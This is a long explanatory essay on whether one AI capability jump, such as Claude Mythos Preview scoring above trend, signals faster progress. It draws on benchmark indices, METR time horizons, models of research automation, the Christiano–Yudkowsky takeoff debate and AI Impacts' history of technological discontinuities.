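# Should one jump in AI capability trigger a policy response to faster progress ahead?

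## What separates a capability jump from a faster rate of progress?

AI companies release new models every few months, and research groups score each one on standard tests called benchmarks. The best scores have mostly risen along fairly straight lines when plotted by release date, so forecasters can roughly predict how capable next year's models will be. Occasionally, a model scores far above the line. Companies, governments and outside evaluators must then judge whether faster progress has begun, because it would leave them less time to prepare for any dangers later models might pose.

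A *capability jump* is one model scoring well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. The *rate of progress* is how much a capability measure rises per unit of time, or the slope of the trend on a chart. A single model is enough to identify a jump, but measuring a rate requires at least two models from different dates, and detecting a change in the rate requires more.

### The two measures

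The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from results on 41 benchmarks, giving more credit for doing well on the hard ones. The index combines many benchmarks because a single test can no longer rank good models once they all score near 100 percent.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and suppose that

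score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and α fixes how steeply scores climb around that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once, 1,324 of them in the original paper. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, because other models took both tests.

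The zero point and unit of that scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by fixing the scores of two models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, keeps its own version, AECI. It draws partly on internal benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

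A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times professionals on software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 has one of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon measures difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. A model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

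Time horizons grow exponentially, so their rate of progress is measured as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that this doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, and Ho and colleagues compare that finding with their own. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). A straight line on the ECI and a steady doubling of the time horizon are therefore much the same trend in different units.

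Both measures have weaknesses that matter when a conclusion rests on one model. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Some Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, so a jump in the index may come largely from one kind of skill. One of the time horizon's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate its precision. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the time horizons of single models changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, for instance, raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's result,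 including one that looks like a jump.

### How large is a jump?

Points on an index mean little to most people, so a jump is usually converted into time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a sudden advance by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. In its example, a chart of chess programs' ratings, a jump in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress.

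Dividing a model's gain by the earlier rate of progress converts the gain into months, but people do the calculation differently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher on AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis from that spring, gives the earlier rate as 15.7 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about six months of progress, and Todd gets the same figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But two of those months had already passed, so the model was only about four months ahead of trend. The "over eight months" in the first title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28, the ratio of the new slope to the old one. Its writer had read the scores off a graph by eye and suspected that this explained the mismatch. The four-month figure is the smallest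 of the three and the one that fits the definition of a capability jump.

Whether a model looks like a jump depends as much on its release date as on its score. If Anthropic had announced the same model in August, it would have fallen on the existing trend line and wouldn't have looked like a jump. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster on a chart, even when the gain per year hasn't changed.

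An apparent jump can also come from the scale used to measure capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder again. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement across the 2-to-30-minute range could make a model appear many months ahead of the trend.

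### One score, several histories

Suppose a company releases one model a quarter, and the first three score 138, 142 and 146 on the ECI. Scores are rising by 4 points a quarter, or 16 a year, which is realistic given Epoch AI's estimate that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the trend held, the fourth model would score 150, but it scores 154. The company has made six months of progress in three, and its model is three months ahead of the trend.

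At least four continuations fit what everyone has seen so far.

| What happened | At the jump | 3 months later | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off reading | 154 | 154 | 158 | 162 | 166 |
| Level shift | 154 | 158 | 162 | 166 | 170 |
| Doubled rate | 154 | 162 | 170 | 178 | 186 |
| Doubled rate that fades | 154 | 162 | 170 | 174 | 178 |

If the jump is a one-off, later models score as though it had never happened. Part of the example's score of 154 may have been measurement error. Epoch AI also gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly as wide as two quarters of progress in the example. The gain may also have been real but come from a method that did not improve the company's later models. The ability would then remain available, but the best score would stay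 flat for a quarter while the old trend caught up.

A *level shift* is a lasting step up after which progress continues at the old rate. Every later model is 4 points better than it would have been, and the company stays three months ahead of its old schedule.

The doubled rate begins at a *trend break*, a date when the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI estimates that one occurred in April 2024. After that, the best ECI score rose about 90 percent faster than in the previous two years. Epoch AI connects the speed-up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, but the first of these came out only that September.

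When the score of 154 arrives, no statistical method can choose among these histories, because all of them contain the same four scores. The next release starts to separate them. A score of 154 points to a one-off reading, 158 to a level shift and 162 to a doubled rate. One quarter later, the corresponding scores would be 158, 162 and 170, with the doubled rate further from the other two. Noise in real scores makes these gaps harder to detect and lengthens the detection delay, the time between a real trend break and the point at which the data establish it.

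Real progress can also combine a jump with a faster rate. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so a level shift and a trend break came together. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fit best. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, did a similar analysis of the AECI scores that METR had charted that autumn, and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the old one matched them quite well. This is one person's redrawing of a chart with wide error bars, but it shows that the same points can support different interpretations.

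The case in the last row of the table is hard to identify early because, for six months after the jump, its scores are identical to those of the doubled rate. Then the old rate returns, leaving a lead of 12 points, or nine months, over the original line. This could happen if the company had been enlarging its training runs twice as fast as before and then ran short of money or chips. Anyone who announced a trend break would have been right, since progress did speed up, but a forecast that extended the steeper line by two years would have been badly wrong.

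A *faster growth regime* is a higher rate of progress that lasts because its cause lasts. The definition includes the cause because scores alone can show that progress has been fast, but a forecast depends on whether the cause will continue. Todd applied this distinction to Mythos. He argued that an unusually large increase in training compute would bring future capabilities forward without allowing Anthropic to keep up the pace. If AI systems had begun to do much of the work of developing better AI systems, which is called *AI research automation*, the speed-up could persist. He thought a fluke or a burst of compute was more likely, but he did not rule out any of these explanations.

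### Danger now and speed later

A model far above the trend might call for a response because the model itself is dangerous, or because it is evidence that later models will come sooner. The two reasons need different evidence, and most existing safety promises were motivated by concern about the model itself.

Those promises are commonly *if-then commitments*, made in advance, to take stated protective measures if a stated, observable condition, called the *trigger*, comes true. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, the trigger is a model's ability to guide a malicious user through producing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model has that ability must prevent users from extracting the advice and thieves from stealing the model, and must hold the model back until both safeguards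 are in place. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, because it protects them if the model arrives soon and requires little beyond testing if it arrives late or never.

That trigger depends only on whether a model has the ability, regardless of whether the model is on the trend line or far above it. A developer worried about weapons advice should therefore respond to the 154 by testing for weapons advice, whichever row of the table applies. Some companies have also written thresholds about the pace of research, and the row matters a great deal for those.

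A government might expect serious trouble from models that score 170. On the old trend, such a model would arrive 15 months after the jump. A level shift alone would cut the wait to 12 months, and a level shift followed by a doubled rate of progress would cut it to 6. For a score of 186, the waits would be 27, 24 and 12 months. The level shift takes three months off every wait, and the doubled rate halves what is left. A safety standard that takes ten months to write would be ready for the 170 model after a level shift alone, but four months late if the rate also doubled. Whether one jump should trigger a policy response to faster progress depends on these waits, so a test of the new model's present abilities cannot settle the question.

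Evaluators have already seen a case in which the two reasons supported different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the day the review appeared, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

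## Why might one jump speed up later progress, or leave its pace unchanged?

Scores alone cannot show whether faster progress will last, so a forecast depends on what caused the jump. The first three causes in the table usually leave the rate of progress unchanged, and the other three can raise it.

| Cause of the jump | What to expect from the next models |
|---|---|
| Unusually large training run | A level shift if later runs grow from the new size, a flat stretch if they shrink back |
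| Gains released early or all at once | Little improvement for a while, then the old trend |
| Tuning to the benchmarks | Ordinary results on unfamiliar tests |
| New training method | Faster progress until the method runs out of room |
| New investment | The old rate at first, then faster progress once new chips are running |
| AI research automation | Faster progress, which lasts only if the feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of research |

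### Causes that usually leave the pace alone

ECI scores rise with the logarithm of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. A run with four times the expected compute would therefore put a model about 9 points above trend, or nearly seven months ahead at 16 points a year. To gain another 9 points the same way, the company would have to quadruple its compute again, on top of its normal growth.

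An early release makes a model look further ahead, but a period with no gains follows. Suppose a company that gains 4 points a quarter brings one release forward by three months and keeps the next release on its planned date. Outsiders see a model 4 points above trend, and then the best score doesn't move for six months. If the company instead saves up its improvements and releases them together, the flat period comes before the jump.

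Developers can also raise benchmark scores, sometimes by accident, without improving much else. A participant in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small survey from August 2025, expected some "training to the test" on a set of research tasks, "even if unintentional". The set was small and fixed, so models could do well on it without learning skills that transfer to other work.

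### New methods and new money

A new training method can start a steeper trend, as reasoning models did in 2024. How long that trend lasts depends on how much further the method can improve. The writer Gwern, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes progress as "stacked sigmoids", a series of S-shaped curves in which each method improves quickly and then levels off. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The method behind earlier Go programs had stagnated, so the trend that AlphaGo can look like it continued would have stopped without a new method. A jump from a new method may therefore only replace growth that the old method can no longer provide.

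An impressive model can also attract investors. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, which Astral Codex Ten explains, includes a "wakeup" after which investors pay for much larger training runs. Individual companies already benefit from a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop through the wider economy to be slower. Money can't remove every obstacle. Local opposition, for example, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chips ordered after a jump will usually arrive too late for the next model, so that model's score will be little evidence of whether investment is speeding up progress. A one-time increase in spending would raise the level of capability but not its long-term growth rate, which rises only if spending keeps growing faster than before.

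### From faster coding to faster progress

AI research automation differs from the other causes because its effect can grow with each model. A new model automates some of AI researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, so researchers find better training methods sooner. Those methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. The next model is more capable than it would otherwise have been, and it automates more of the work.

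Parts of this loop are already running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company works faster because it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though no system can yet design its successor on its own. It also reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because coding is only part of research. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

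overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding five times as fast. Work that took ten hours now takes six, with one hour spent on coding and five on everything else. The researchers work 1.67 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double their speed.

They also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. If waiting originally took up half of each project, the formula gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.67), so research moves only 1.25 times as fast. Capability speeds up even less, because it also depends on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while training compute has grown four- to fivefold, which means better algorithms account for a little under half of the combined growth. If the share were exactly half, and compute kept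 growing as before, research at 1.25 times the old speed would raise capability about 1.13 times as fast. A company whose coding had become five times as fast would then gain 18 ECI points a year instead of 16.

The losses could be smaller than in this example. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, but now that code is quicker to produce, they may test an idea they would previously have spent days discussing. In a July 2026 contribution to METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa allowed for some of this flexibility and argued that the eightfold rise in code implies that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive. But his estimate treats the new code as equivalent to the old, and models may write more lines than people do for the same result.

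The effect of limited chips is harder to estimate. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but its findings are inconclusive. If labour is a good substitute for chips, research will speed up almost as much as researchers do, but if it is a poor one, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

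### When the feedback sustains itself

In a short July note, METR's Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) introduced the model behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They ask whether the feedback could become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no people or chips. Better AI makes research more productive, but each discovery leaves harder problems for the next researcher. The acceleration sustains itself if the productivity gain outweighs the growing difficulty.

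Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. One unit of algorithmic efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement, which adds 6.5 ECI points if better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The condition therefore holds when one ECI point adds at least 15 percent to research effort, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is approximately 1.

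A doubling of algorithmic efficiency shows why the threshold exists. If the return to research is 1, developers must double their research effort each time efficiency doubles, or efficiency will grow more slowly. Each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, research effort also roughly doubles, and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. Above that threshold, growth speeds up. If each point adds only 9 percent, research effort rises by about half, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The feedback then dies out unless the company adds enough people and chips to make up the difference.

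Cunningham and colleagues put the current figure at roughly 9 percent per ECI point. Claude models gained 16 ECI points after February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and researchers' labour is only part of research effort, so the true average may be lower.

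But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest model. If the whole gain had come with the last 8 points, it would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, and Whitfill and Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback that passes the threshold may later fall below it. AI will probably improve some parts of model training more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. Total compute falls to 55 percent of the original amount, and further improvements to that process cannot bring it below 50 percent. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. The gains could also stay confined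 to tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics. An index that relies heavily on those tasks would then overstate the change elsewhere.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold and concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a system has crossed it. More chips or staff can speed up progress on either side of the threshold. Just above it, the feedback builds so slowly that it looks like ordinary improvement.

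Burtsev's measure is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the research gain that carries through to the next model with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is 1.5, a small lead can grow at most 1.5-fold per development cycle, however quickly the other work goes. With six-month cycles, a lead of 2 points could become 4.5 points after a year.

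### How likely is a large speed-up?

In a 2025 survey, METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 18 people for the chance that AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace for some two-year period before 2029. At that pace, effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight of the respondents had experience of AI research or AI forecasting. The other ten were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in forecasting tournaments but weren't AI specialists.

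The experts' median estimate was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The participants then gave estimates on the assumption that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Both groups would have learned little from better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

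These are the opinions of 18 people, and METR itself calls them only suggestive. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger panel whose median expert expected, in late 2025, that the best score on a hard coding benchmark would reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed. This doesn't prove that progress will triple in speed, but it weakens the case for relying on the low estimates. Policymakers also don't need a bar as high as a tripling, since even a doubling could make a new safety standard arrive too late.

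### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from useful to powerful enough to transform the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, output took about 25 years to double. By the same reasoning, he argued, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

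Gradual progress can still be fast. In Davidson's model, which follows this approach, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs to all of them in about three years. Christiano still gave an abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an abrupt takeoff. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that a small technical improvement can have an enormous effect once it crosses a threshold. His example was that human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans built nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas AI companies work hard to make their systems useful and would find such improvements earlier. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that small changes in design can bring very general abilities. He also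 compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average and grows if it produces 1.001.

The models of research automation contain such a threshold, which supports Yudkowsky's point that two nearly identical systems can have very different outcomes. How quickly they diverge depends on how long each cycle takes. Neutrons multiply many times a second, but a new AI model takes months to build, so a factor of 1.001 per AI model would make no visible difference for years. An abrupt change would need a much larger factor, much shorter cycles or a discovery that the models of research automation don't include. Yudkowsky considered all three possible.

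Christiano and Yudkowsky also read individual jumps differently. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the AlphaGo jump. He thought such jumps happened where few people had been investing, and expected fewer of them as investment in AI grew. On his view, a jump in a crowded field is a reason to look for a special cause, and a real acceleration should show up in several models before it becomes extreme. Yudkowsky gave single results more weight. In another exchange with Christiano, he said that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the reported result was true.

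A moderate jump does little to settle their disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expected many trends to look smooth until shortly before a catastrophe. If he is right, an observer who waits for several fast models in a row may wait too long, and the absence of a jump isn't reassuring either.

### How to identify the cause

Some explanations are fairly easy to check. An evaluator can give the model tasks that its developer has never seen, which would expose tuning to the benchmarks. The dates on which the company finished training its last few models would show whether it had released one early or saved up improvements for a single release. An analyst who knows how much training compute was used could work out how many points of the jump the size of the run explains. If much of the jump remains unexplained, researchers can apply the new method to small models and see whether further work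 on it keeps producing gains. To track investment, analysts can follow chip orders and data centre construction over the following years.

Automation is harder to detect from outside. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute, and how much of their research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. It also suggests randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI. No single measure is enough, because a company could, for example, cut its research staff to save money without having automated their work. Public competitions offer another kind of evidence. In one, contestants train a small language model as quickly as possible, and in April 2026 METR sorted the contributions into those made by humans and those made by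 AI agents.

Figures that companies publish can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders don't know the starting share. It could have grown from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending, how fast their algorithms are improving, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The strongest sign of self-sustaining feedback would be algorithmic efficiency that grows faster over several successive models while the company's staff and chips grow no faster than before.

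## How often have jumps in technology been followed by faster progress?

When nobody knows what caused a jump, the history of other technologies gives a starting estimate of what will follow. The largest collection of cases comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers looked for sudden advances in technologies ranging from pyramids to particle accelerators. They wanted to know how often progress is abrupt because people disagree about whether AI will reach human level suddenly. They counted jumps more carefully than they tracked what came afterwards, so answering this section's question requires a closer look at their individual cases.

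### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Grace (2020), one of its researchers, gives the number of trends as 37 in one part of a summary and 38 in another.

The researchers measured each jump with the same subtraction that put Claude Mythos Preview about four months ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that is at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of trend.

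AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a century or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the jump surprising. Of the 88 jumps recorded, 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, since one event can cause a jump in several trends.

Nuclear weapons are the best known of the ten. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers could not reach it through a series of slightly better bombs. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

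The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, depended on a different kind of threshold. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but that progress couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. When one did, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so years of improvement showed up in the record at once.

In 1858 the new steamship SS Great Eastern had roughly six times the volume of its nearest rival, but this jump had less to do with technology than some other jumps. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, built it for a passenger trade that never had enough customers, and it ran at a loss for years.

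Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. They were the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), metal pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

### How common are jumps in general?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because it chose the measures most likely to contain one. It found candidates by collecting about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward for them, and by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The figures could also be too low, because some of the datasets cover only short periods and may miss jumps outside them.

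The size of a jump also depends on the curve that a researcher fits to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of trend if ships had been growing exponentially. But a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and would have reached infinity around 1869, fits the sizes of Royal Navy ships better. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. A similar problem affects the data on the time needed to travel around the world in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 27.5 years ahead of trend if each halving of the time counts equally, but only one year ahead if each hour saved counts equally.

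Sempere later estimated the frequency of jumps from a less selective sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He thought 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the jumps looked big to him. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. For technologies that do have such a jump, he put the chance at about 1 percent a year. He raised these figures to 30 percent and 2 percent a year for AI, based on his experience as a forecaster rather than a calculation.

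A member of the AI Impacts team replied that 4 in 50 seemed reasonable but might be too high. AI Impacts had already examined seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and three had passed its test. But some of these categories were as broad as "robotics", and a broad category is more likely to contain a jump than any one technology within it, so the rate for single technologies should be substantially lower. Another critic rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight almost any event looks smooth on some graph, including the Industrial Revolution. He thought it more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it.

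That criticism has some merit for policy, since a government can be surprised by progress that specialists expected. In any case, how often jumps happen is only a small part of what an observer needs to know after seeing one. The observer also needs to know how often jumps are followed by faster progress in the following years.

### What happened after the ten largest jumps

The table gives AI Impacts' estimate of each jump's size and what the available records show about the years that followed.

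| Jump | Years ahead of trend | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | about 9,000 | Much faster progress for a century, then no new record for nearly 4,000 years |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | about 400 | No longer ship until 1899 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | The cable failed within weeks |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Better cables after about 30 and 60 years, too few to measure a rate |
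| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | No higher shot until a rocket in 1942 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | No new record until 1937, then much faster progress until 1974 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 | Another jump in 1937, then roughly the old rate until 1981 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | No later data |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | No later data |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | Much faster progress for a few years, then no new record at ordinary pressure for over 30 years |

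Three of the ten jumps have too little later data to judge. Of the other seven, progress sped up after three, stopped or fell back after three, and returned to roughly its old rate after one.

The pyramids are the oldest example of faster progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives the Pyramid of Djoser a height of 62.5 metres, compared with about 13 metres for the tallest known earlier structure. Within about a century, Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

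Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures, followed a similar course in much less time. Physicists had been raising the highest working temperature by 0.41 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. In 1986, researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors. The big jump came a year later with another member of the family, and the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. At ordinary pressure, a 1987 prediction of faster progress would have been right for only a few years. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record then stood for more than 30 years.

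Aviation produced the longest-lasting acceleration, but it was slow to appear. Ocean liners had gained about 0.2 knots a year since the 1840s. The 1919 flight averaged 106 knots, and the next faster crossing came 18 years later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* lists aircraft speeds of 288 knots in 1945 and 1,569 knots in 1974. An observer checking ten years after the 1919 flight would have found no new records and might have concluded that progress had not sped up.

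The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun, a German weapon that shelled Paris from about 75 miles away, were each the result of a great deal of effort to improve one measure, and their records then stood for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) shows much faster progress after 1942, but rockets caused it. Someone who compared only the slopes before and after 1918 might wrongly count the gun as the start of an acceleration.

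The first transatlantic telegraph cable sped up messages only briefly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports that the cable took more than sixteen hours to carry a message from Queen Victoria and failed after six weeks. For the next eight years, messages went by ship again. The second cable lasted, so the gain became permanent, but two improvements in sixty years are too few to show much about the rate of progress.

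Bridge span length comes closest to a one-time jump that left the rate of progress unchanged. The longest span grew by about 12 feet a year between 1826 and 1929. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record in 1931, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* counts the Golden Gate Bridge as a smaller jump in 1937. From 1937 to 1981, the record rose by only about 10 feet a year.

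Some cases outside the ten are also relevant. The yearly gain in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour with the Fairey Delta 2. After a jump in 1943, the brightest artificial light grew brighter by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, compared with half a percent a year before. AI Impacts did not count that jump as robust because the earlier data were sparse. After the Eiffel Tower, by contrast, nobody built anything taller for about four decades.

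### Do jumps and faster progress go together?

Grace noticed that the rate of progress had changed fairly sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She concluded that if the relationship is real, a jump greatly raises the chance of more fast progress, but she called this a quick observation that needed checking.

The figure of 14 in 15 is the share of trends with a rate change that also had a jump at the time. Someone who has just seen a jump needs the reverse, the share of jumps that came with a rate change. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 14 of them (70 percent) changed rate at one of their jumps. But those 20 trends had 88 jumps in total, and Grace's count shows only that at least 14 of the 88, or 16 percent, came with a rate change. The true share is higher if some trends changed rate at more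 than one jump.

Some of the link between jumps and faster progress probably also comes from how jumps are measured. Suppose a technology suddenly starts improving 14 times as fast, as superconductors did, without any step up at the start. After one year it has made 14 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts would record a 13-year jump. A large enough increase in the rate therefore counts as a jump even if no single invention was exceptional. If the rate only doubled and new records arrived every few months, each record would be only a few months ahead of the old trend, which is too little to count as a jump.

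AI Impacts used a rule to decide when a trend had become steeper. After one jump it generally kept using the old rate to predict the next record, but after two in a row it started a new, faster trend. Under this rule, one jump is too little evidence to change a forecast, though the rule was a convenience for handling historical data and nobody tested it as a forecasting method.

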